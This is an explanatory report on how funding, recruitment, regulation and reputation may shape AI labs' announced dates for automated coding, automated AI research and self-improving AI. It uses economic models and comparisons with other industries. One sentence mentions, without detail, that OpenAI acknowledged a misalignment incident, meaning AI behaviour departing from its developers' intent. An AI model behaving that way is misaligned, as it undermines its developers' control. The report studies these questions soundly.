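# Commercial and political incentives behind AI companies' announced automation timelines

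## What AI companies have announced and how motives could shape it

An automation timeline is a public statement of when AI will reach a stated level of ability in programming or AI research. Several of the companies that develop the most capable AI models have issued such statements since the start of 2025. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it more likely than not that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These companies stand to gain if investors, recruits and governments believe their timelines.

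Whether motives shape the announced timelines also matters to people who don't invest in AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Participants saw two dangers in handing AI research over to AI: people would understand and control the work less well, and they would have less time to respond to its results. A government has reason to prepare now if it believes the announced date of 2028, but may wait if it thinks the date is a sales pitch.

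### The milestones

According to Toner and colleagues, two roles drive research at most labs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design the experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. The jobs overlap, but the split helps to tell the announced milestones apart.

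An automated coder is an AI system that can do essentially all the work of a lab's software engineers. An automated AI researcher also has the scientists' skills and can carry out AI research projects with little human direction. Recursive self-improvement goes further, with AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

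People disagree about how far apart these milestones are. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) argues that AI can already automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it is unclear how much of AI research it can automate. It also argues that this gap may matter less than it seems, because the field advances mostly by scaling up a working system and fixing what breaks, which seldom takes a radically new idea.

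Public claims rarely match the definitions exactly. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In the same answer he said that a programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure. An AI system could therefore write all the code and still fall short of the definition of an automated coder.

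### Forecasts and goals

A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen, while a goal is what the speaker is trying to bring about. A company can sensibly set a goal that it will probably miss, because a hard deadline helps to organise the staff. A missed goal, unlike a missed forecast, may therefore not be a sign of an error of judgement or bad luck.

In an October 2025 livestream that also covered its new corporate structure and spending plans, OpenAI (2025) presented what The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described as the company's first official research timeline. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the dates internal goals and said they might be quite wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then called them "plausible" and recalled that the company had missed earlier goals "miserably". A few minutes later, while explaining why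 OpenAI might need far more computing capacity, Altman came close to making a forecast, saying of the same research programme that "we think it will" succeed.

Listeners also blur the line between goals and predictions. A reporter for The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction", while Toner and colleagues kept the word "goal". Clark cites OpenAI's target, along with the similar aims of other labs and start-ups, as a reason to expect progress, since hundreds of billions of dollars now back them. This is reasonable, but because Clark's forecast draws partly on OpenAI's goal, treating the two as independent opinions counts some of the evidence twice.

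### Six prominent claims

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also spoke about AI engineers on the company's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025). Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI lab xAI, gave a date for AI "smarter than any human" in a Davos interview published by the World Economic Forum. Musk's standard is at least as high as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

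| Speaker | Date | Milestone | Deadline | Put as | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025 | It becomes possible to build an AI agent with the skills of a good mid-level engineer | During 2025 | Forecast | Investors and analysts |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code, then possibly all of it | Three to six months, then twelve months | Forecast | Foreign-policy specialists |
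| Jakub Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An AI "research intern" that speeds up the lab's researchers | September 2026 | Goal | The public, by livestream |
| Jakub Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal | The public, by livestream |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 possible, 2027 at the latest | Forecast | Business and political leaders |
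| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI system able to train its own successor without human involvement | End of 2028 (about 60%) | Forecast | Readers of Clark's newsletter, Import AI |

The dates are not directly comparable because each refers to a different milestone. Only Clark gives a probability for the listed claim, and also gives 30% for 2027. Amodei was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in a broader claim, that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer.

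### What an early or a late date can bring

AI companies have several incentives to announce early dates for automation. Investors will pay more for a share in a company that is about to automate expensive work than for one that is decades away. An early date also makes it easier to justify a compute commitment (a contract or announced plan to buy or rent computing capacity over several years), because the machines will soon run something very valuable. Zuckerberg announced Meta's "AI engineer" in the same post as a plan to spend $60–65 billion in 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*). Researchers are scarce and may prefer to join the lab that looks likely to achieve automation first. Bold dates attract press coverage that cautious ones would not. In Washington, a short timeline strengthens the case for treating AI as a matter of national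 security, and Amodei argued for controls on chip exports in the same talk as the coding forecast. Urgency can also help a lab influence new rules, which at worst leads to regulatory capture, where a regulated company shapes the rules to favour itself over its rivals.

Other pressures favour a late date or a vague one. Workers and voters who expect to lose their jobs may turn against the company that tells them so. A lab that says it is close to recursive self-improvement invites officials to ask what safeguards it has. A listed company that gives investors a firm date and misses it risks a lawsuit. Companies try to limit that risk with disclaimers. Meta's call, for example, opened with a warning that results might differ materially from what executives said and that the company had no duty to update their remarks.

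The same executive may have reason to give investors an early date and a regulator a vague one, so readers cannot tell from the existence of incentives alone whether an announced date is skewed early or late.

### Five ways an incentive can act

The crudest way motives could shape an announced timeline is by leading an executive to lie, for example by telling investors to expect an automated AI researcher in 2028 while privately expecting one in 2035. Proving this takes evidence of what the executive believed at the time, such as an internal forecast. A missed date isn't proof, because honest forecasts can also be wrong.

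An executive can also mislead without saying anything untrue, by choosing what to disclose. Toner and colleagues found that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". For example, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its research-intern goal. It reports that in mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, which makes full automation sound near. It also reports that more than half of the agents' recent successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI could have left out these last two findings, as a company that wanted only to impress would have done.

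Companies also choose when to make announcements. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* pointed out that OpenAI published that post a day after acknowledging an incident of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. OpenAI may have welcomed good news that week, but its goal had a September deadline, so it had reason to report on it in September anyway. The dates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

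Speakers also have room in how they word a forecast. Within a month, Zuckerberg described one expectation in three ways. On Joe Rogan's podcast, in remarks that Nolan quotes, he said that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer. On the investor call at the end of January, he said 2025 was the year in which such an agent "becomes possible to build". When an analyst asked about the year's products, he added that people should not expect to see an AI engineer "extremely widely deployed" in 2025. All three statements can be true, but someone who heard only the podcast would have expected much more than someone who also heard his answer to the analyst.

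OpenAI's definition of a "research intern" is similarly loose. In 2025 Pachocki described it as a system that would meaningfully accelerate the company's researchers. In 2026 OpenAI defined it as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The newer definition is more precise, but OpenAI published it in the same post in which it announced that it had met the definition.

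Finally, announced timelines can be slanted even when the speakers are sincere, partly through a selection effect in who gets to speak. Amodei recounts that the future founders of Anthropic were among the first to conclude that AI systems keep improving as developers add data and computing power, when many people inside and outside OpenAI doubted it. People with that conviction start labs and join them, and doubters tend to work elsewhere. Lab leaders would therefore give earlier dates than the average expert even if none of them cared about money. Reporters then add a second filter, because a specific date makes a better story than an expression of uncertainty.

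Motivated reasoning, the habit of testing welcome conclusions less strictly than unwelcome ones, can add to the slant. Musk ended the Davos interview by saying that it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". He was talking about living happily, but a forecaster who followed this advice would sincerely give early dates. Clark, by contrast, claims to have reached the 60% figure "reluctantly", which, if true, makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. However, such a claim is easy to make, and readers cannot check it.

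### Motive and falsity

A company can have a motive to make a claim that is true, as when it advertises a product that works. In May 2026 Anthropic said it saw early signs that AI was speeding up AI development, and promised to publish more about it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column on politics and business, called this "a positioning play" by a company that has built its brand on responsibility, but added that the admission was still real. Toner and colleagues also found, from private conversations, that heavy use of AI tools inside the labs is "real and widespread, not merely marketing hype". That finding is about current use, though, so it only modestly supports any particular date for full automation.

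A motive affected a forecast only if the speaker would have acted differently without it. If Amodei had no company to finance and would still have made the same forecast in the same words, the incentive changed nothing, however large it was. If he would have held the same view but kept quiet, the incentive explains why he made the forecast public, but not why he chose that timeframe. The incentive changed the forecast itself only if he would otherwise have given a later date or expressed more doubt. Nobody can observe what he would have said. The nearest substitutes are to compare what he tells different audiences, or to compare his forecasts with those of people who know as much and have nothing to sell.

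Arithmetic shows how much a motive should discount a claim. In an invented example, a listener initially sees a 30% chance of an automated AI researcher by 2028, and thinks a lab on course to build one would announce the date 90% of the time. The same pattern holds for other numbers.

- If a lab that was off course would announce the date only 20% of the time, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 66%.
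- If incentives push that 20% up to 60%, the estimate should rise only to about 39%.
- If the lab would announce the date 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 30%.

A strong motive can therefore make an announcement uninformative, but that doesn't make the announcement evidence against the date. The estimate would fall below 30% only if labs that were behind schedule announced the date more often than labs that were on schedule, which might happen if the labs that were behind needed money most.

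Listeners can also judge the argument separately from the speaker. Clark bases the forecast mainly on public data. The best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Clark also includes less flattering results. When AI systems had to improve small language models by further training, the best scored 25–28% as of April 2026, against 51% for human researchers. Anyone can check these figures, and they don't depend on who employs Clark. A motive could still affect which figures Clark chose and how Clark got from them to 60%, a step that rests on judgement rather than calculation.

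## What economic theory and other industries lead us to expect

The more likely a lab would be to announce the same date even if it were off course, the less that date should change a listener's expectations. Economists have studied how much listeners should believe cheap talk, meaning statements that cost the speaker nothing and that listeners cannot check at the time. Most automation timelines are cheap talk. For example, OpenAI paid nothing to name March 2028 as its goal for an automated AI researcher, and nobody outside the company could check the date when they heard it.

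Cheap talk can still inform people. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her ability when the employer does not. If Sally would dislike any job that was too hard or too easy for her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can take her word. If the hard job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. In a middle case, she would like to exaggerate a little for higher pay, but not so much that she ends up with work she can't handle.

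An AI lab may be in that middle position. It would like investors to think automation is closer than it is, but investors who expect an automated AI researcher next year will want the lab to deliver one on time.

### How a known bias limits what a lab can say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of communication between parties whose interests partly align, and its simplest version can be applied to automation timelines.

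1. The truth is a number from 0 (automation is distant) to 1 (automation is imminent). The lab knows it. The listener starts out thinking that every value is equally likely.
2. The lab makes a statement, which costs nothing.
3. The listener forms an estimate of the truth and acts on it, for example by deciding how much to invest.
4. The listener's loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and the truth. The lab's loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and a number that is higher than the truth by an amount b.

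The number b measures the lab's bias, and both the lab and the listener know its value. If the truth is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the lab wants the listener to settle on 0.6.

A lab cannot credibly state an exact number here. If listeners believed exact numbers, a lab whose true number is 0.5 would say 0.6. Listeners who saw through this would subtract 0.1, so the lab would say 0.7, and so on indefinitely. Vague statements can be credible because, if a lab has only a few statements to choose from, even the smallest exaggeration may be bigger than it wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour) the lab reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of a proof but confirmed the theorem that such equilibria exist.

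*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works out the case where b is 0.1. The lab can credibly say only two things, which we can call "distant" and "near". We call the dividing line between them t.

- A listener who hears "distant" knows that the truth lies between 0 and t, and so estimates the midpoint, t/2. A listener who hears "near" estimates (t + 1)/2.
- A lab exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two statements. If it preferred "near", labs just below the line would say "near" as well, and the line would be in the wrong place.
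- That lab wants the listener to believe t + b. It is indifferent only if t + b lies halfway between the two estimates, so t + b = t/2 + 1/4.
- Solving this gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

When b is 0.1, the line between "distant" and "near" falls at 0.3, and listeners estimate 0.15 if a lab says "distant" and 0.65 if it says "near". A lab at 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both estimates, so it has no preference between the two words. A lab at 0.2 wants them to believe 0.3. Saying "distant" leaves their estimate 0.15 too low and saying "near" would leave it 0.35 too high, so the lab admits that automation is distant even though it would prefer to exaggerate.

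A third statement is impossible at this level of bias because the same indifference condition makes each interval 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one below it, and three such intervals would not fit between 0 and 1. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, derives the general rule, though with the bias on the listener's side. Smaller biases allow more statements. Once b reaches 0.25, the dividing line drops to 0, every lab says "near", and listeners learn nothing.

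| Bias (b) | Credible statements | Estimates listeners settle on | Share of listeners' uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.50 | 0% |

(Uncertainty here means the listener's expected squared error.)

The intervals are uneven. At a bias of 0.1, "near" covers 70% of the possibilities and "distant" only 30%, so a lab that says automation is further off than people think tells them more than a lab that says it is close. The wording matters less than it seems to. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the employer understood the code. If every lab that is not far behind would give a date similar to March 2028, that date means only "near", however exact it sounds.

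The lab's bias makes listeners less certain but not, on average, too optimistic. They estimate 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in the other 70%, which averages to the true mean of 0.5. The bias also hurts the lab, whose expected loss is about 0.041, against 0.01 if it could commit to telling the exact truth. A lab with nothing to hide therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders check its claims.

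These results assume that listeners know the speaker's bias and correct for it. Many people listening to an AI company don't know how strong its incentives are, and some simply believe what it says. Blume and colleagues describe related models that relax these assumptions. When some listeners are credulous, or when lying leaves the speaker worse off, speakers exaggerate and experienced listeners learn to discount what they say. When listeners are unsure whether the speaker is biased, an unbiased speaker can convey low values exactly, because a speaker who wanted to exaggerate would not choose them. Nobody has measured b for an AI lab, so we can't use the model to calculate how many months to add to an announced date. It still gives us reason to expect vague claims, and to take more notice when a company gives a date later than its incentives would lead us to expect.

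### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

An early date can please investors and alarm regulators. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a speaker facing such opposed reactions can be more honest in public than in private.

In their model, the truth has two possible values, and each audience chooses between two actions. In the invented example below, each number is what the lab gains or loses by leading an audience to believe the truth rather than the opposite.

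| Truth | Investors | Regulators | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation is near | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Automation is distant | −3 | +4 | +1 |

Suppose the lab speaks to investors in private. If automation is distant, telling the truth would leave it 3 worse off than lying, so it would say "near" in either case, and sensible investors would ignore it. In a private meeting with regulators it would say "distant" in either case, and they would ignore it too. In public, it has to tell both groups the same thing. Honesty then leaves it better off than lying, by 3 if automation is near and by 1 if it is distant, so both groups can believe the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

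This result is sensitive to the payoffs. If regulators' good opinion were worth only 2 to the lab when automation was distant, the total in the bottom row would fall to −1 and the lab would tell everyone that automation was near. Mutual discipline also requires the payoffs to depend on whether automation is actually near. If an early date always brought in the same amount of money and caused the same regulatory trouble, the lab would say whatever suited the more valuable audience. The payoffs might well differ. A lab on the verge of automation can use new capital at once, while a lab that is years away would have to work under strict rules for longer before it achieved automation.

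A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. A lab might have good reason to be candid with officials in private but exaggerate when investors are also listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and compare it to letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the writer knows the subject will read them. They proved that a speaker with reason to be honest to each audience in private also has reason to be honest in public, but that the reverse does not hold. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes how a speaker communicates with the first.

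Sometimes the speaker does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will win a promotion and wants both to stay. If each would stay for a chance at the promotion, the boss does better by not saying who will win. An AI lab would be in the same position if investors already leaned towards thinking automation was near and regulators towards thinking it was distant. The lab could keep both groups happy with a public statement too vague to change either group's belief.

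In practice, AI companies cannot always separate their audiences. Regulators can listen to Meta's calls with investors, and investors can watch Amodei speak to foreign-policy specialists. The model is therefore easiest to test when a company's private claims later became public.

### Costly signals and reputation

A costly signal is an action that shows belief because it would be expensive to take without that belief. The standard example in economics is education. Employers can infer something about an applicant's ability from a degree if earning one is much harder for people of low ability. An AI lab's compute commitment could be a similar signal, because a company that signs a binding contract for several years of computing capacity will lose a lot of money if demand for AI falls short.

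But a commitment, however large, is evidence for a particular timeline only if the company would regret it if that timeline were wrong. A lab might want the same computers to serve chatbot customers, in which case the contract shows confidence in sales rather than in automated research. The lab may be able to cancel, or may be spending other people's money. The contract can also give the company a new motive to promote the timeline, since a company that owes large payments needs investors to keep believing in the date that justified them.

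Investors seem to reward product announcements that contain evidence and are relatively hard to reverse, and to ignore those that a company can easily take back. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found this pattern by measuring how share prices moved when companies announced products in advance.

Reputation can keep a company's announcements honest even when a false one carries no direct penalty, because people who remember it may not believe the next one. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) models early product announcements as cheap talk and shows that a concern for reputation lets them convey part of the truth about a product's quality. For this to work, listeners must find out the truth while the speaker still cares what they think. OpenAI's goal of a research intern by September 2026 came due within a year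 of being announced. A claim about the 2030s puts less of a reputation at risk, because the executive who makes it may have left by then, or may already have raised all the money the company needs.

### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

In all these models, the truth is fixed before anyone speaks. Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, instead start from the idea that promises about a technology can change what happens to it. A promise attracts money and staff, rivals join in for fear of falling behind, and governments plan for the promised future, all of which makes the technology more likely to arrive.

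Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of building an automated AI researcher by 2028 if it raises $10 billion, and a 50% chance if it raises $50 billion. Suppose also that investors will provide $50 billion if they believe the chance is 50%, but only $10 billion if they believe it is 20%. Either estimate is then correct if investors believe it. The lab can therefore announce 50% without lying, even though the chance becomes 50% only because investors believe the announcement.

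This makes track records harder to interpret. Hitting a date does not prove that a lab believed in it when announcing it, because the announcement may have attracted the funding that made the result possible. If announcements can have this effect, Clark's decision to count OpenAI's target as a reason to expect progress makes sense. But funding secures chips and staff more reliably than it produces discoveries, and promises can attract funding for a long time without coming true.

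*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies a related view to AGI. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and fades when results disappoint, whereas "deep hype" promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Because the promise has no deadline, nobody can check it now, and it never clearly fails. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this vagueness helps AGI's promoters. A loosely defined technology appeals to many kinds of investor, and its promoters can change its aims after a failure. They can create urgency by presenting AGI as close, yet avoid being held to account by presenting it as uncertain. On this argument, warnings of catastrophe serve the same purpose as promises of abundance, since both make AGI seem inevitable and its developers indispensable.

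The paper is theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves selected statements by prominent figures in the industry and sorted them under nine kinds of uncertainty, including when AGI will arrive, what it will be worth and who will govern it. The paper asserts that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles, competitive pressures, and the need to maintain leadership". Testing this would require a full list of dated forecasts, a list of funding rounds, and an estimate of how often the two would coincide by chance, none of which the paper has. One of its own examples also fits the claim poorly. In 2011, long before the current investment boom, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028.

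The theory is also hard to disprove, because it treats near and distant dates, and hopes and fears, as signs of the same process. It fits open-ended talk about AGI better than it fits automation timelines with a named milestone and a deadline, such as OpenAI's research-intern goal, which came due. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as almost entirely speculative, which AI progress since 2025 has made much harder to defend.

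### What companies do before they sell shares

Unlike AI so far, other industries have large numbers of companies with similar motives and known outcomes. The closest match to a lab raising money is a company about to sell shares.

Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, compared the disclosures of listed companies that were about to issue more shares with those of similar companies that were not issuing any. Starting six months before the offering, the issuers sharply increased their disclosures, especially in the categories where managers had the most freedom. The increase tended to be largest where existing shareholders were selling some of their own shares, and current and future earnings did not explain it.

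Share prices suggest that some of this was hype. Prices rose before the offering both for companies that had kept their disclosure steady and for those that had increased it. When the offering was announced, prices dipped only slightly for the first group but fell much further for the second, which later earned negative returns relative to the comparison companies. If the extra disclosures had simply informed investors about a good business, there would have been no reason for prices to fall back.

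However, forward-looking statements, the category closest to an automation timeline, did not become more frequent. US securities law discouraged them before an offering, so the companies may have held back statements they wanted to make. The sample was also limited to 41 small industrial companies and dates from 1992, according to Shroff, Sun and colleagues (2013) in *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*.

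In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed its restrictions on what companies may say before a share offering. Shroff and colleagues compared issuers before and after the change, both with their own behaviour at other times and with similar companies that were not issuing shares. After the reform, issuers published about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases in the 90 days before filing for an offering. This returned them to their normal level, because under the old rules they had published less than usual before offerings.

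The additional news was disproportionately good. If managers had been hyping the stock, companies that released more good news before the offering should have done worse afterwards, but they did not. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices narrowed by about 17%, a sign that outsiders felt less at a disadvantage. The usual price drop of 2–3% when a company announces an offering also shrank by about 0.7 percentage points. Shroff and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to rule out hype. They also cite other work that found hype before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US rules on corporate reporting, but none afterwards.

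For AI companies, the studies imply that a cluster of optimistic statements before a funding round would show that the company chose when to make them, but not that they were false. The studies also suggest that rules affect what companies say. A private company that raises money from venture capitalists does not face the same pre-offering restrictions as a company selling shares to the public, so its executives may be freer to talk.

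Companies can also inflate their reported profits. In *Earnings Management and the Long‐Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998) studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time, using US data from 1980 to 1992. They examined accruals, the part of reported earnings not yet received as cash, such as a sale the customer has yet to pay for. Accounting rules leave managers some discretion over accruals, so unusually high ones can indicate inflated profits. Shares in the 25% of companies with the most aggressive accounting returned about 20% less over the following three years than shares in the most conservative 25%. The aggressive group also made about 20% fewer further share offerings.

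Teoh, Wong and Rao (1998), in *Are Accruals during Initial Public Offerings Opportunistic?*, found a matching pattern in profits, which were high in the year of the offering and poor afterwards. This is consistent with managers inflating reported profits, but a fast-growing company also normally builds up bills that its customers have not yet paid, and it may go public at its peak because that is a sensible time to sell shares.

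An automation timeline gives executives even more freedom than an accrual, because no auditor checks a forecast about 2028. Auditors do examine accruals, and an accrual has to reverse within a few years if the cash never comes.

### Products announced before they exist

Software companies have long announced products well before they could sell them. A product that arrives very late or never is called vaporware. In a 2001 study, Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao examined 123 important software products that companies had announced ahead of their release between 1985 and 1995. About 47% were more than three months late.

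An announcement of this kind can benefit a company even if it is false. In a model Levy describes in *Vaporware*, customers do not know when a company's upgrade will be ready. By promising it soon, the company persuades them to wait instead of buying from a competitor. Companies whose upgrades are a long way off make this promise falsely, so customers hear much the same thing from them as from companies whose upgrades really are close. A company may also want to scare off rivals. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models a firm that exaggerates its plans to discourage others from developing the same product. An AI lab that claims to be close to an automated AI researcher could discourage competitors in the same way, although it might instead provoke them into spending more.

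Lateness is weak evidence of any such scheme, because software tends to be late anyway. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84% failed to finish on time, within budget and with every planned feature. Many of these projects would have missed an honest engineer's estimate too. To detect a motive, one would have to show that companies missed their public dates by more than their private ones.

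Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that failed to introduce a product by the promised date, and found that announcing the delay cut a company's market value by 5.25% on average. A listed company therefore has some reason not to name a date it expects to miss. The penalty is probably weaker for a lab with no publicly traded shares, or for a date presented as a goal rather than a forecast.

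### Self-driving cars

Tesla's promises about self-driving cars are a closer parallel to AI companies' timelines than late software projects are, because nobody knew when the technology would work or what equipment it would need. In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but this did not happen. In April 2019 he told investors that he was very confident of having self-driving taxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car.

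Tesla had a lot to gain from announcing early dates. It was charging customers thousands of dollars for a "Full Self-Driving" package that depended on future software, and ten days after the 2019 presentation it announced plans to raise about $2 billion from investors. Lang and Lundholm's results give reason to look for this pattern. But Musk made optimistic forecasts in most years, so some were bound to fall close to a sale of shares or debt. Sincere overconfidence would also explain why the forecasts erred in the same direction for so long.

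The lawsuits against Tesla show how hard it is to hold a company liable for predicting the wrong date. In 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed a shareholder suit, partly because some of the disputed statements concerned future plans. In 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the same court allowed California buyers to sue as a group over claims that included a statement that the cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. US law thus gives executives more freedom to say when something will happen than to say what a product can do today. AI companies have the same reason to make their boldest claims about the future rather than about their current products.

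A self-driving car must handle rare events safely on public roads, and regulators and crash victims can stop a company that releases one too soon. But a lab can benefit from an unreliable AI researcher long before it is fully autonomous, by using it internally and having people check its work. Tesla's delays are therefore a better guide to how executives behave under these incentives than to how late automated AI research will be.

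### Predictions to test

Sincere enthusiasts would give early dates too, so the timing and audience of a claim are better evidence of incentives than how early the predicted date is. An enthusiast should give investors and legislators about the same forecast, and revise it when new technical results arrive. A forecast that responds to incentives should change with the audience or with the company's need for money. A company could also emphasize different things to different audiences without changing its view, so the strongest test is to compare claims about the same milestone.

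| Influence on the claim | Direction | Timing | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Early | In the months before a funding round or share sale | Earliest for investors, above all in private |
| Justifying compute commitments | Early enough for the contract to pay off | When a deal is announced or comes under criticism | Investors, lenders and suppliers |
| Recruiting staff | Early, and no later than rivals' dates | During hiring drives or after a rival's announcement | Researchers and engineers |
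| Attracting attention | Early and specific | Around product launches | Journalists and the public |
| Discouraging rivals | Early | Before rivals commit to similar projects | Competitors and their backers |
| Winning government support | Early, with stress on foreign competition | Before decisions on export controls, energy or procurement | Officials and legislators |
| Avoiding regulation and public anger | Late or vague | When new rules or job losses are in the news | Regulators, workers and voters |
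| Avoiding lawsuits | Vague or heavily qualified | When the company sells shares or reports results | Shareholders and customers |
| Sincere belief, including selection effects | Often early | After new technical results | The same for everyone |

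## Whether the claims pay: investors, recruits and public attention

A company gains from announcing an early date for automation only if it changes what people do. Investors clearly react to new AI products, some researchers to enormous pay offers, and journalists to alarming predictions. It is much harder to show that any of them react to the date itself, because companies often announce dates alongside products, spending plans or job offers.

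### Bond and share prices around new models

Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies, which compare how prices move around certain events with how they move at other times. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, applied this method to US government bonds, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose government bonds because these have no direct connection with AI. If investors think AI might transform the whole economy, even the price of a safe payment due in 20 years should change.

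Yields, the annual returns to buyers of the bonds, fell around the releases. The average fall was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi took the same measurements around 5,000 sets of random dates. Movements this large occurred about 4% of the time when they measured 15 trading days on either side of each date, and 13% of the time with 30 days on either side, which is too often to rule out chance.

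They also checked what each release did to forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events. For 17 of the releases, the median forecast date for a general AI system moved earlier, and bond yields fell clearly. For the other 13, it moved later, and yields hardly changed. In the shorter window, the more the forecast date moved earlier, the more yields on 20-year bonds tended to fall (a rank correlation of 0.59), but this link disappeared in the longer window. These results are the best evidence that investors care how soon powerful AI will arrive.

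However, the yields fell, which is surprising. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers such as the government should have to offer them higher yields. The same goes for people who expect AI to kill them. Falling yields could therefore mean that investors expect slower growth, or think extreme outcomes less likely. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, offers the more optimistic explanation that faster growth makes government debt safer. By official US estimates, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, tax revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would instead improve the government's finances, and investors would accept a lower yield on its debt. So we can't tell from the bond market whether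 the releases made investors more hopeful about AI.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, and his results cast doubt on the link between yields and timelines. His sample of 47 models included 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. AGI forecasts shifted in similar ways around both kinds of release, so beliefs about when AGI will arrive cannot by themselves explain the opposite moves in yields. Yield changes also did not differ meaningfully between releases that brought the forecast date forward and releases that pushed it back.

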